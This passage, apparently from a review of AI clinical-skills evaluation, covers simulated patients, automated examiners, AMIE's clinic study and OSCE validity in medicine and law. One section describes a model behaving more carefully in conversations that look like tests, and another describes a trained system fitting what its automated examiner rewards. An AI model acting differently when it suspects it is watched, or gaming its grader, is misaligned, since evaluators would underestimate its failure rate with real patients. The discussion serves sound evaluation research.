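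Yao and colleagues chose GPT-4 to mark all the candidates. The best average was 62.35 out of 100, from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although leading models were scoring above 90 on multiple-choice medical questions. Yao and colleagues conclude that clinical skills are harder for language models than medical knowledge. The low scores may partly reflect the marking, since a sensible question that is missing from the answer bank earns no marks. The candidates all date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how current systems would perform.

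An automated examiner can mark one part of a consultation well and another poorly. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B had the highest mark for closing, 85.77, but this was the part where GPT-4's marks as examiner agreed least with the experts'. The experts also marked only GPT-4's own answers, so nobody checked how well the automated examiner marked answers in the other candidates' styles.

### Training for the psychiatric interview

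MedQA-CS tests whether a model can mark like a doctor, but it cannot show the effect of replacing the patient with software too. The psychiatric study allows that comparison, because the Google team ran the same 60 scenarios with human patients and with simulated ones.

The team tested whether practising on simulated patients would make a language model better at a first psychiatric interview. They trained Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, on the simulator by reinforcement learning, with an automated examiner scoring its conversations. They compared it with the same model without this training and gave both the same instructions and tools, so any difference between the two came from the training. The study included no human clinicians as candidates, so it does not show how either system compares with a psychiatrist.

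In the trial with people, 32 psychiatrists played the patients by text chat. The team chose psychiatrists over actors because the person playing the patient had to judge, message by message, whether the candidate had earned the guarded information. Each psychiatrist played the same case to both systems, in random order and at least 48 hours apart, without knowing which was which. Fifteen other psychiatrists marked the transcripts, with one marker per transcript, and nobody marked both transcripts from the same scenario.

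The trained system had the higher total mark in 46 of the 60 pairs. Its average for clinical skills was 3.04 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 2.32 for the untrained system. The markers rated its list of possible diagnoses as appropriate in 68.3% of consultations, against 33.3% for the untrained system. The psychiatrists playing patients reported that the trained system met 82.0% of the items on a communication checklist and the untrained one 65.2%. But the difference on a general patient questionnaire was small enough to be due to chance (3.01 against 2.79 out of 5).

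Interview length probably accounts for much of the improvement. The trained system took a median of 60 turns and the untrained one eight, which is hardly enough for a psychiatric history. The largest gains were in asking about past illnesses and other physical symptoms, as one would expect if training mainly taught the model to keep asking questions. The difference in length may also have weakened the blinding, since a psychiatrist who played the same patient twice could easily have noticed it.

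### The same scenarios marked three ways

The team then had Gemini 3.1 Pro mark the 120 transcripts that the psychiatrists had already marked. Finally, the team replaced the patients with the simulator. Both systems interviewed it four times in each scenario, and Gemini marked those conversations. These comparisons used the clinical score before any penalties.

The study reports the gain from training as an effect size. For each scenario, the team subtracted the untrained system's mark from the trained system's. They then divided the average difference by the standard deviation, which measures how much the differences vary between scenarios. The last column shows how many of the 60 pairs the trained system should win given this effect size, if the differences follow a bell curve.

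| Patient | Examiner | Effect size (95% interval) | Expected wins out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist | Psychiatrist | 0.71 (0.47 to 1.02) | 46 |
| Psychiatrist | Gemini | 1.48 (1.21 to 1.86) | 56 |
| Simulator | Gemini | 2.11 (1.84 to 2.52) | 59 |

The actual number of wins was 46 when psychiatrists marked the human-patient transcripts and 55 when Gemini marked them, very close to these predictions. Replacing both the patient and the examiner with language models made the effect of training look three times as large.

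### Why the automated examiner found a larger gain

The rise from 0.71 to 1.48 came entirely from the change of examiner, since the transcripts were the same. But Gemini didn't necessarily give the trained system a larger advantage in marks than the psychiatrists did. Suppose that training raises the mark by ten on average with either examiner. If the differences have a standard deviation of 14 marks when psychiatrists do the marking, the effect size is 10/14, or 0.71. If Gemini marks more consistently and the standard deviation is 7, the effect size is 1.43.

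Some of the rise probably comes from this. Different psychiatrists marked the two transcripts in each pair, so if one was stricter than the other, that could create or hide a difference. Gemini marked both transcripts, so its strictness cancelled out within each pair.

The other likely cause is bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro had supplied the training scores, so the trained system had learned to do what this examiner rewards. Interview length may also have contributed. Gemini tended to find larger gains when the trained system's interview was longer by a wider margin (a correlation of 0.41). The correlation for the psychiatrists' marks was only 0.18, which could be chance.

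The psychiatrists and Gemini differed most over treatment plans. On the same transcripts, the effect size was 0.31 using the psychiatrists' marks and 1.10 using Gemini's. The psychiatrists judged the recommended treatment comprehensive and appropriate in only 46.7% of the trained system's consultations, so the smaller effect size is plausible.

### Why the trained system did better in its own simulator

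The rise from 1.48 to 2.11 is easier to interpret because the average gain itself increased, from 0.21 to 0.34 on the 0-to-1 clinical scale. The untrained system scored 0.10 higher with the simulator than with the psychiatrists who played patients, which suggests that the simulator was an easier patient for any candidate. The trained system scored 0.23 higher.

The extra 0.13 is about what one would expect from familiarity. The trained system had practised with the same simulator over a very large number of conversations. The 60 scenarios were not in its training data, but the way the patient responded was familiar. The trained system took a median of 16 turns with the simulator and 60 with the psychiatrists, while the untrained system took eight with both.

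Other explanations are possible. The software for the simulated consultations differed from the chat system the psychiatrists used, and the study did not separate the effect of the software from that of the patient. The psychiatrists may also have been more reluctant to reveal secrets than the case files specified. Testing the trained system on another developer's simulator would help settle the question, since any advantage from familiarity should shrink.

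The trained system's familiarity with the simulator seems to have mattered most for rapport. Its marks for communication with simulated patients were near the top of the scale, but they had almost no correlation (0.09) with its marks in the same scenarios with human patients. Its marks for taking a history correlated much more closely (0.62). A simulator like this one may therefore be a reasonable test of whether a candidate asks the right questions, but it is a poor test of whether people would open up to the candidate.

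### The correlation of 0.14

A simulated examination might exaggerate the overall gain and still show which cases improved most. To test this, the study ranked the 60 scenarios by how much better the trained system did than the untrained one, once with human patients and once with simulated ones. Gemini marked both sets. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.14, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.40, so a large gain with a simulated patient was almost no guide to whether training had helped when a psychiatrist played the same patient. When psychiatrists marked the human consultations, the correlation fell to 0.09.

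Some of this disagreement is noise. A difference between two scores contains the random error of both, and each system met each human patient only once. Even among simulated runs of the same scenario, the gain in one run had a correlation of only 0.41 with the average gain in the other three. More simulated runs would reduce only the simulator's noise.

The automated examiner, Gemini, was also poor at judging individual pairs when the patients were human. It gave the trained system the higher mark in 55 of the 60 pairs, and the psychiatrists did so in 46. They agreed on 41 pairs, all in favour of the trained system. Always choosing the trained system would have matched the psychiatrists on 46. In the five pairs where Gemini preferred the untrained system, the psychiatrists all preferred the trained one, though Gemini's marks for those pairs were nearly tied. Kappa was −0.14, slightly worse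 than chance.

The automated examiner's marks still correlated moderately with the psychiatrists' marks, at 0.57 or 0.58 within each system's transcripts. Gemini could tell good consultations from bad ones to a useful degree, but not well enough to determine which of two systems had handled a particular patient better.

### Another company's examiner

The Google team checked whether Gemini favoured a model from its own family by having OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna mark the same simulated consultations, this time with penalties included. The check used all 127 simulated scenarios, from which the 60 came.

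| Examiner | Trained system | Untrained system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.564 | 0.294 | 0.270 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.443 | 0.278 | 0.165 |

The trained system was still clearly ahead, but its lead was 39% smaller. Changing the examiner lowered the untrained system's score by 0.016 and the trained system's by 0.121. We would expect this if some of what the model learned was specific to how Gemini marks. This isn't proof, because the scoring formula squares its result, which widens differences among high scores. GPT-5.6-Luna also did not mark the transcripts with human patients, so we can't tell from this check which of the two models marks more like a psychiatrist.

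### The failures that remained

The trained system made serious errors even with the kind of examiner it had trained for. It omitted at least one critical question in 60.6% of the 127 simulated interviews, compared with 96.9% for the untrained system. This measure is strict, since an interview counts if even one item on a long list is missing.

The team also wrote 256 adversarial cases, in which patients hid a crisis behind a minor complaint, pressed for an unsafe prescription or refused care.

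| Error | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Did not send a patient in acute danger to urgent care | 30.5% | 12.9% |
| Missed a warning sign of serious harm | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Recommended an unsafe treatment | 6.2% | 0.8% |

Unsafe recommendations almost disappeared, but the trained system still underestimated the danger in 33 of the 256 cases. Typically the patient had hidden the crisis inside an ordinary medical story, for example by mentioning access to a means of suicide in passing. A safety filter can block a dangerous prescription in the system's output, but it cannot detect a question that the system failed to ask.

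These failure rates come from cases written to cause failure, so they can't be used to estimate how often the system would fail in a clinic. They are useful because someone can read the 33 conversations. Finding 33 with human patients would have taken about 256 more role-plays, more than twice as many as in the whole trial with psychiatrists.

### Students with a typed patient and a spoken one

Patient simulators also have a large role in teaching, where the candidates are people who have had no chance to adapt to the software. Yanagita (2026) reports a crossover trial with 48 fifth-year medical students at Chiba University Hospital in Japan. Each student attended two sessions and interviewed the same two patients in each, one with depression and one with appendicitis. In one session the student typed to GPT-4o, and in the other the student spoke to a physician who played the patient. Half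 of the students began with GPT-4o, and the sessions were at least three days apart.

Two specialists marked the interviews using items from a standard form for observing trainees. The students averaged 23.9 points with the human patient and 22.7 with the software. The 1.24-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.001) and is about three quarters of the standard deviation among students. The students did better with the human on history taking and overall competence. They were equally satisfied with both versions and felt about the same rapport, but said they took a more active part in history taking with the software.

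The trial does not show that GPT-4o was a worse patient, because students typed to GPT-4o but spoke to the human patient. Typing is slower, and a typed patient cannot wince, hesitate or look away, which matters a good deal in a case of depression. Typing also lowered doctors' marks in the pilot for Google's August trial, so it could plausibly explain the students' result on its own.

The marking changed too. The specialists had a video of each spoken interview but only a chat log of each typed one, so they had more to go on for the human patient and almost certainly knew which patient was which. A trial that could separate these effects would have four versions: a human patient who types, a human who speaks, a simulator that types and a simulator that speaks. If students did equally well with both typed patients, the original difference would be due to typing.

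Students may still learn as much from a simulator as from a person playing the patient. Zhang and colleagues had 14 students practise for two weeks with either EasyMED or human standardized patients, then swap. In the first two weeks, test scores rose by 15.5 points in the EasyMED group and 12.2 in the other. With only seven students in each group, and gains that varied by seven or eight points from student to student, that difference could easily be chance. The result is compatible with equal learning or with a moderate advantage for either method.

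### Where simulated stations are useful

The safest use of a simulated examination is to check whether a change has helped or harmed a system. In the psychiatric study, the trained system scored higher in every clinical category with all three combinations of patient and examiner, but the true gain was fairly large. With a smaller change, a simulator that favours systems trained on it could make a loss look like a gain. Developers should therefore test on a simulator they did not train on and use an examiner from another company.

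The simulator is also useful for screening. Both systems scored higher with it than with people, so a system that does badly with the simulator is probably not worth testing with actors. For the same reason, passing with the simulator is much weaker evidence of how a system would do with people.

Evaluators still need human patients to estimate how large an improvement is, or to decide how a system handled a particular case. They can save money by running every scenario in simulation and only a sample with people, then using the sample to estimate how far off the simulated marks are. They should choose that sample at random rather than pick the scenarios where two systems differ most in simulation, because a correlation of 0.14 means those are unlikely to be the scenarios where the systems differ most with people.

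Simulation is most useful for finding rare and dangerous errors. An evaluator could run Mr Reid's call several thousand times, varying his mood, his wording and how much he plays down the pain. Software could then pick out every call in which the candidate did not clearly tell him to ring for an ambulance, and a doctor could read those transcripts. A confirmed error would count if Mr Reid's replies were believable, even if the rest of the simulation was unrealistic. Actors could then play the versions that had led to the most errors. Even if the simulated calls produced no errors, actors should still play him, because a real Mr Reid may hide his symptoms in ways that no case file describes.

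## Whether exam scores predict performance with real patients

Every result so far comes from an examination in which an actor, a psychiatrist or a language model played the patient. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) points out that examiners usually want to know how a candidate would perform in real life, and that they use simulation as a substitute for observing this directly.

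### Kane's four links

The measurement theorist Michael Kane breaks the argument from a performance to a decision into four links. Each link is an assumption that may be false. For an examination that includes Alan Reid, the caller whose "indigestion" is probably a heart attack, they could fail like this:

| Link | Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The mark captures what the candidate did. | The examiner gives credit for "call an ambulance if it gets worse". |
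| Generalization | The total reflects how the candidate would do on other cases in the same kind of test. | Most of the stations concern the heart, and the candidate knows little about headaches. |
| Extrapolation | Performance in the test reflects performance in real life. | The candidate questions actors patiently but hurries real callers. |
| Decision | The result is a sound basis for the action that follows. | A clinic lets the system advise parents of sick babies, whom the test never covered. |

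A strong link cannot make up for a weak one. A hundred varied stations with perfect marking would support the first two links but not the third. The fourth can fail even when the other three hold. Cook and Hatala give the example of the PSA blood test, which is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening because it leads to unnecessary biopsies and to treatment that often does not help.

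Cook and Hatala also warn against reading much into the word "validated". It means only that somebody collected evidence, which may have been unfavourable. Strictly speaking, the evidence applies only to the purpose, setting and group of candidates that it came from. Even if an OSCE were proven to predict how doctors behave, it might not predict how a language model behaves.

Extrapolation is the hardest link to test because the evidence has to come from outside the examination. Researchers can follow candidates into practice, or they can send the actors who play patients in the examination to see them there.

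### Complaints against Canadian doctors

The best-known study of the first kind, *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007), followed 3,424 doctors who had taken Canada's 20-case licensing OSCE between 1993 and 1996. The outcome was the number of patient complaints that regulators in Ontario and Quebec judged valid during each doctor's first 2 to 12 years of practice. There were 696 such complaints, and 17.1% of the doctors had at least one.

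The table shows how the complaint rate changed when a doctor's score was two standard deviations lower. A figure of 1 means no relation. Tamblyn and colleagues adjusted for the doctor's sex, specialty, country of training and province.

| Score | All valid complaints | Complaints about quality of care |
|---|---|---|
| OSCE: communication | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| OSCE: data gathering | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| OSCE: problem solving | 1.02 | 1.01 |
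| Written: multiple choice | 1.25 | 1.29 (could be chance) |
| Written: clinical decisions | 1.51 | 1.77 |

Scores for communicating with an actor playing a patient predicted complaints years later, but scores for data gathering and problem solving did not. A written exam predicted complaints at least as well as the OSCE, which is evidence against the assumption that tests higher up Miller's pyramid better predict performance in practice.

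Patients can tell when a doctor is rude but may not notice a missing question, so complaints may be a poor measure of clinical skill. This can be only part of the explanation, because the written decision score did predict complaints about quality of care. Tamblyn and colleagues suggest that the choice of questions mattered more. The written problems covered only the steps where doctors tend to make harmful errors, while the OSCE's checklists covered the consultation more generally. The researchers recommend choosing OSCE items as the written problems were chosen, and Mr Reid's short mark sheet and its automatic failure are based on the same reasoning.

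The communication score was useful for identifying a group of doctors who might need help, but poor at identifying individuals. Doctors in the bottom quarter had 4.26 valid complaints per 100 years of practice, compared with 2.51 in the top quarter. In any one year, more than 95% of doctors in the bottom quarter had no valid complaint, and two thirds of all complaints concerned doctors in the other three quarters. The true relationship between scores and complaints is probably stronger than measured, because only three or four of the 20 cases tested communication and the score's reliability averaged 0.41.

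American evidence shows much the same pattern. *The Past, Present, and Future of the United States Medical Licensing Examination* (Tsichlis, Del Re and Carmody, 2021) describes two studies that compared scores on the US clinical skills examination with later ratings of the same doctors as residents. Communication scores had a weak correlation with the ratings, and data-gathering scores had none.

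Examiners can also get this information without an OSCE. *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice* (Han, Hamstra and colleagues, 2023) covers 9,340 physicians whose training programmes had rated their professionalism and communication. Those rated below the target in their last year of training were more likely to receive complaints in their first year of practice.

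These findings should worry evaluators of AI, because the human evidence is weakest for data gathering, where AI systems earn marks most easily. In Maria Lopez's case from Google's video trial, history taking is worth three times as many points as communication. The communication result may not apply to AI either. A doctor who is kind to an actor probably has a habit of kindness formed over years with all sorts of people, while a chatbot's kind manner comes from its training. Nobody has yet followed chatbots long enough to learn whether that manner prevents complaints.

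### Actors who arrive unannounced

In the second kind of study, an actor books an ordinary appointment with a doctor who has agreed in advance that such visits may happen but doesn't know which patient is the actor. Afterwards the actor fills in a checklist, sometimes using a hidden recording. The method measures what the doctor does in ordinary practice, the top level of Miller's pyramid, on a case the researchers already know.

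In a 1991 study in the *BMJ*, Rethans and colleagues tested Dutch general practitioners on the same standardized cases in their own surgeries and in an examination they knew about. The doctors did less in their surgeries. Their scores in the two settings were almost unrelated until the researchers adjusted for consultation length. Some of the gap therefore reflects time pressure instead of ignorance. A doctor with a full waiting room skips questions that seem unlikely to matter, which may be the right decision.

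Evaluators could use the same method on AI at little cost. An actor would open the public version of the service and type as Mr Reid, with the operator's agreement but without any signal to the system that this was a test. This would test the product that patients use, with its usual settings, memory and safety filters, instead of a version prepared for a trial. It would not show how people use the product when they are frightened, because the actor follows a script.

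### The end of Step 2 Clinical Skills

One complaint against Step 2 Clinical Skills (Step 2 CS), the practical part of the US licensing examination, was the weak evidence that its scores extrapolated to real patients. According to Tsichlis and colleagues, the National Board of Medical Examiners used real patients in its first examination, in 1916. By the late 1950s, studies had found that marks depended more on the examiner than on the candidate, and the board dropped the bedside test in 1964. A test with standardized patients became compulsory for graduates of foreign schools in 1998, and Step 2 CS extended the requirement to American graduates in 2004.

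The sponsors suspended Step 2 Clinical Skills in May 2020 because of the pandemic and planned to bring back a better version. The following January, USMLE (2021) announced that they had abandoned the plan. In USMLE's *Discontinuing Step 2 Clinical Skills* (2021), David Johnson, speaking for the sponsors, said that the decision was not due solely to the pandemic, the cost or doubts about the examination's value.

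Critics objected to the USMLE Step 2 Clinical Skills exam from the start. By 2020 it cost American students $1,300 and foreign graduates $1,600. Most American students passed on the first attempt, and nearly all the rest passed on the second without further preparation, so one estimate put the cost of finding one student who failed more than once at over $1.1 million. Candidates learned only whether they had passed in each of three broad areas, so they had little guidance on how to improve. More than 16,000 people signed a student petition to end the exam.

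Critics also suspected that the examination mostly tested spoken English. After it ended, the body that certifies foreign graduates began to require an English test, and its president remarked that the pass rates were similar. Similar pass rates are weak evidence for the critics' suspicion, because the two tests may have failed different people.

Supporters of the examination argued that the public reasonably expects somebody to watch a doctor with a patient before granting a licence. They also valued its effect on teaching. *The Florida Clinical Skills Collaborative*, which describes a regional group set up to fill the gap the examination left, accepts many of the criticisms but credits the examination with making schools and students take clinical skills seriously and with providing a national standard. On this view, a high pass rate is partly a sign of success, because students prepare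 for a test they know they will face.

Predictive evidence does not seem to have decided whether licensing exams were kept. Canada had better evidence than the United States, thanks to Tamblyn and colleagues, but its licensing OSCE also ended. *Conducting an objective structured clinical examination under COVID-restricted conditions* reports that the Medical Council of Canada tried to move the exam online but gave up because of the short time available, the logistics and the number of candidates.

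Some educators now want to use OSCEs mainly for teaching. Pau and Chen, in *Reimagining the OSCE for Learning in Competency-based Education*, argue that supervisors can judge ordinary history taking well enough on the wards. They would keep stations for situations that trainees rarely meet or that are hard to control, including the use of AI in patient care. They cite papers on the move away from high-stakes examinations, including one by Kevin Eva and Beth-Ann Cummings in *Medical Education* (2026), subtitled "How narrow conceptions of validity in high-stakes testing undermine competence". The subtitle concerns Kane's fourth link, since a test may rank candidates accurately and still do harm if schools and students start to aim for the score, a risk that developers also run when they train models on rubrics.

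### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE with real patients at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. A hundred adults with urgent care appointments chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The clinic then sent the transcript and a summary to the clinician who would see the patient.

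A physician watched every conversation through a shared screen, with instructions to stop it if the patient seemed to be in danger, became very distressed or asked to end it. The supervisors did not stop any conversations, but they added something three times, once to ask further questions to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

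Having no stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. The patients were also low-risk. Clinic staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere, and the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint concerned mental health. No participant needed to go to an emergency department, so someone like Mr Reid should never have reached AMIE. The study is good evidence that AMIE can hold ordinary conversations with urgent care patients under supervision, but it provides no evidence about whether AMIE would recognise a heart attack.

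Three internists read each patient's records eight weeks after the appointment and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list included that diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments (90%). AMIE ranked it in the top three for 75% and first for 56%. Other physicians then compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the clinicians, without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate or safe the plans were. The clinicians' plans were more practical (P = 0.003) and more cost-effective (P = 0.004).

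These results look much less impressive than AMIE's lead over doctors in acted examinations. In the August 2026 trial with actors, AMIE put the right diagnosis first in 90% of its text consultations. We would expect a drop of this size if acted cases were tidier than real ones, but the two kinds of study differ in too many ways to compare directly.

The clinic version was a different system, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without medical fine-tuning. After 50 conversations, the team switched to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow, so the study itself tested two different models.

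The patients were not a random sample of the clinic's callers either. The clinic booked 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and 100 patients completed a conversation. To take part, patients needed a laptop or desktop computer, an account on the clinic's website and English as their main language. They tended to be younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients. The cases that actors play come from a blueprint, which includes the emergencies that this clinic had filtered out.

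The comparison with clinicians is even harder to interpret, because the clinicians had help from AMIE, whereas the doctors in the acted trials worked without its notes. Clinicians returned surveys on 60 of the appointments, and had been able to read the transcript or summary before 44 of them. In 57% of those 44 cases, the clinician thought that AMIE's conversation had definitely or probably changed what they did. Clinicians could also examine the patient and read the medical records, which AMIE could not.

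For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so AMIE's answer counted as correct if it matched the opinion of a clinician who may have already read AMIE's list. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher for these patients than for those with a confirming test, but the difference was not significant. A trial could avoid this problem by withholding the transcript from a randomly chosen half of the clinicians until they had written down their own diagnoses.

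The conversation ratings in Brodeur and colleagues' study are more informative about extrapolation. Physicians rated AMIE's conversations more highly than in the first acted trial, which Brodeur and colleagues interpret as a sign that results with actors carry over to real patients. But the patients' ratings were lower than those actors had given. Fewer than half of the patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential, or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Actors have no medical secrets of their own to protect, so an OSCE is poorly suited to measuring this kind of trust.

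Real patients, unlike scripted ones, may also book for one reason and want to discuss another. Two people had to leave the study because of this, one with a concern related to pregnancy and the other with a concern related to mental health.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford, 2026) reports a much larger gap between test results and results in use. In the experiment, 1,298 adults in the UK each read a scenario, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and imagined being the patient. They then chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

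Bean and colleagues randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot were no better at choosing what to do than people without one, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The group without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

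Information was lost in both directions between people and the models. A relevant condition appeared in about 69% of the models' conversations with people, compared with 94.9% when the models worked alone, partly because people left things out. Bean and colleagues closely read 30 of the transcripts and found that in 16, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information, although the person had the scenario to refer to. In seven of those 16, the person supplied more later. People also failed to use the information in the models' answers. These answers included an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only about a third were correct, so users had to pick out the right ones without medical training.

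The models were also sensitive to wording. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The usual inexpensive tests, multiple-choice questions and simulated users, would not have predicted these failures. On multiple-choice questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where people using them scored below 20%. When the team replaced the human participants with language models, these simulated users did better than people and varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action either in all ten runs or in none. Scenarios that were ten points easier for simulated users were only two or three points easier for people, and the two groups' scores for naming conditions were unrelated. Similarly,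 in the psychiatric study, gains with simulated patients barely predicted gains when psychiatrists played the patients.

Lack of medical knowledge was not the main obstacle to naming a relevant condition, since the three chatbots, all from 2024, could do so alone in nearly 95% of cases. Newer models know more medicine, but they would have to get better at asking questions and making the important answer stand out. AMIE's developers built it to lead the conversation, as a doctor does, so it might lose less information than a general chatbot that waits for questions, but the Oxford experiment did not test this. Its participants were also not ill, and someone with a real, frightening headache might describe it more fully or less coherently.

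People may also say less just because they think a machine will read what they write. *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (University of Würzburg, 2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people wrote reports of a headache or flu-like symptoms. Some believed a doctor would read their report, and others believed a chatbot would. The reports for the chatbot were less useful for judging how urgent the case was, and about 10% shorter (228.7 characters against 255.6). The effect also appeared among people who had the symptoms at the time. The researchers suspect that people doubt whether software can consider their individual circumstances, and that some worry about privacy.

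The participants wrote a single report and were asked no follow-up questions, so a system that asks for missing details might recover much of what they left out. An ordinary OSCE cannot show whether it does, because Mr Reid's script fixes what he reveals and when. The script ensures that every candidate gets the same patient, but it also removes any tendency to tell a machine less.

### A candidate that suspects a test

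Extrapolation also assumes that candidates behave in much the same way during the examination and after it, but human candidates often don't. A student in an OSCE may wash their hands conspicuously and ask every patient how they feel about the problem, because they are probably marked on it. The Dutch doctors did more when they knew that they were taking an examination. The patients in Boston also knew that a physician was watching, and Brodeur and colleagues think this may have discouraged them from challenging AMIE with things they had read online.

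A language model may pick up cues in the text that a conversation is a test. A test patient tends to have one complaint and a tidy history, answer every question, and never step away for ten minutes. The instructions may also mention a time limit. If the model responds differently to conversations with these features, its score measures only how it handles conversations that look like tests. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training may have included many exam cases that rewarded caution and thoroughness, and the model may have learned to be especially careful with anything similar.

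Suppose a system tells Mr Reid to call an ambulance in 99.9% of calls that look like a test and 95% of calls that do not. An evaluator who ran his station 1,000 times would expect one failure and estimate a failure rate of about 0.1%. The rate among real callers would be 5%, which is 50 times as high. Another 10,000 runs would make the evaluator more confident in the estimate without correcting it, because those calls would also look like a test.

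The problem is less serious for doctors, because a licensing body does not rely on the OSCE alone. By the time they practise independently, doctors have spent years working under supervisors who see them tired, busy and off guard. A new version of an AI system may have no such record, so evaluators have to rely more on the examination.

One check is to present the same emergency both as an ordinary exam station and as a conversation in which the patient writes the way real users of the service do, with typing errors, interruptions and unrelated complaints. If the system gives worse advice in the second form, it may have done better in the first because it suspected a test, or the messier conversation may have been harder to follow. In either case, the second result is the better estimate of how it would advise a real patient.

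## Standardized clients in law, social work and other professions

Lawyers and social workers, like doctors, have to question a stranger, work out which facts matter and recommend what to do next. Schools in both professions have adapted the OSCE, replacing the patient with a trained "standardized client". Their results help to show which of the method's difficulties are specific to medicine and which would also arise in testing an AI lawyer or counsellor.

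### Clients who mark their lawyers

The Glasgow Graduate School of Law required its students, more than 200 a year, to pass a simulated client interview before they could go on to qualify. Students played one another's clients, and tutors, who were experienced lawyers, marked the videotapes. *Valuing What Clients Think* (Barton, Cunningham and colleagues, 2006) reports a check of this arrangement in January 2005, in which the student client, the student lawyer and the tutor answered the same 13 questions after each of 234 interviews. The three sets of answers were essentially unrelated. Eight clients said they would not return to the same lawyer, and in seven of those cases the tutor thought they would.

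The team then trained nine people from a group of mostly retired volunteers to play the clients and mark the students. Dundee's medical school, where Harden and Gleeson had developed the OSCE, helped with the training. On the first practice tape, the nine gave totals from 17 to 29 out of 40, while staff had agreed on 15. By the last practice interview, their average matched the staff mark of 30, and six of the nine were within a point of it.

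The mark sheet had three parts. In Part A, the client rated eight aspects of the interview from 1 to 5, such as whether the lawyer listened and whether the client would come back. In Part B, the client ticked off seven facts that the lawyer should have asked about. Part C was a written note of the interview, which a tutor marked out of 6. The total was:

**total = 2 × Part A + 2 × Part B + Part C**

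Students needed 50 out of 100 to pass and 80 for a merit, so a student with full marks in Part A who asked for none of the seven facts would earn a merit. Barton and colleagues weighted the parts this way because the exercise was mainly a test of communication. An evaluator who used the same formula for an AI adviser would reward a pleasant manner far more than competence.

In January 2006, 265 students each interviewed one of the nine clients. The clients' and tutors' ratings now correlated on every item, weakly in Part A (0.15 to 0.37) and more strongly on the factual questions in Part B (0.42 to 0.71). On Parts A and B together, client and tutor gave the same grade in 179 of 254 interviews (70%). Because both gave most students the middle grade, chance alone would have produced about 61% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.24. A marker who graded every student "competent" would have matched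 the tutors 83% of the time. Clients and tutors both failed 14 students, the clients alone failed another 24, and the tutors alone failed another 14.

The tutors' marks were also unreliable. Staff re-marked the 18 interviews that tutors had failed overall and passed eight. In one interview, a tutor gave 33 out of 40 for Part A and the client gave 18. The original tutor marked it again and called it "one of the best interviews I've seen," but seven other trained clients who later watched the tape gave it 18.1 on average, and the other tutors averaged 22.5.

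Barton and colleagues concluded that trained clients were as valid and reliable as tutors as markers. The school switched to client marking the following year, with staff reviewing every fail. The evidence supports the comparison between clients and tutors, but it doesn't show that either could give a student a dependable result, since each student met only one client.

Clients and tutors agreed least on whether the client had understood the lawyer. Barton and colleagues suspect that the clients were right more often, because lawyers tend not to notice legal language. But clients also pick up the vocabulary as they repeat the role, so they have to be reminded in training to imagine hearing it for the first time. A language model playing the client would have this problem from the start, since it already knows what "intestate" means. Its report that the advice was clear would be poor evidence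 that a member of the public could follow it.

### The client interview in England's qualifying examination

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, uses people acting as clients in its national licensing test, the Solicitors Qualifying Examination. The practical half, SQE2, has 16 stations, of which 12 are written tasks, two are speeches to a judge and two are client interviews.

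According to the SRA's *Assessments in SQE2*, candidates have ten minutes to read an email about the client, 25 minutes for the interview and another 25 to write a note of it by hand. The assessor who plays the client marks only skills, such as listening, explaining clearly and winning trust. Markers of the note judge whether the candidate recorded the relevant facts, applied the law correctly and dealt with any ethical problem. An actor can therefore mark the interview without knowing any law. The pilot's organisers trained 31 actors to play the client and mark candidates in one of the two interviews, according to the SRA's *SQE2 pilot independent reviewer report*.

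The same division would suit an AI legal adviser. It would also let an evaluator compare a note the system wrote from its own interview with one it wrote from the complete case file. If the second note were much better, the system's weakness would be its questioning rather than its knowledge of the law.

The pilot also shows that a test can look more reliable than it is. Its 14 stations had a reliability of 0.90 or more, but the SRA's *SQE2 Pilot* (2020) attributes this to an unusually mixed group of volunteers. Data from more than 5,000 attempts at an earlier test for lawyers qualified elsewhere suggested a reliability of 0.81 for 14 stations. The pilot report recommended 18 stations as ideal, accepted 15 or 16, and ruled out fewer than 14. The live examination has 16 stations, and its reliability was about 0.84 at each of its four most recent sittings, according to the SRA's *Solicitors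 Qualifying Examination Annual Report 2024/25*.

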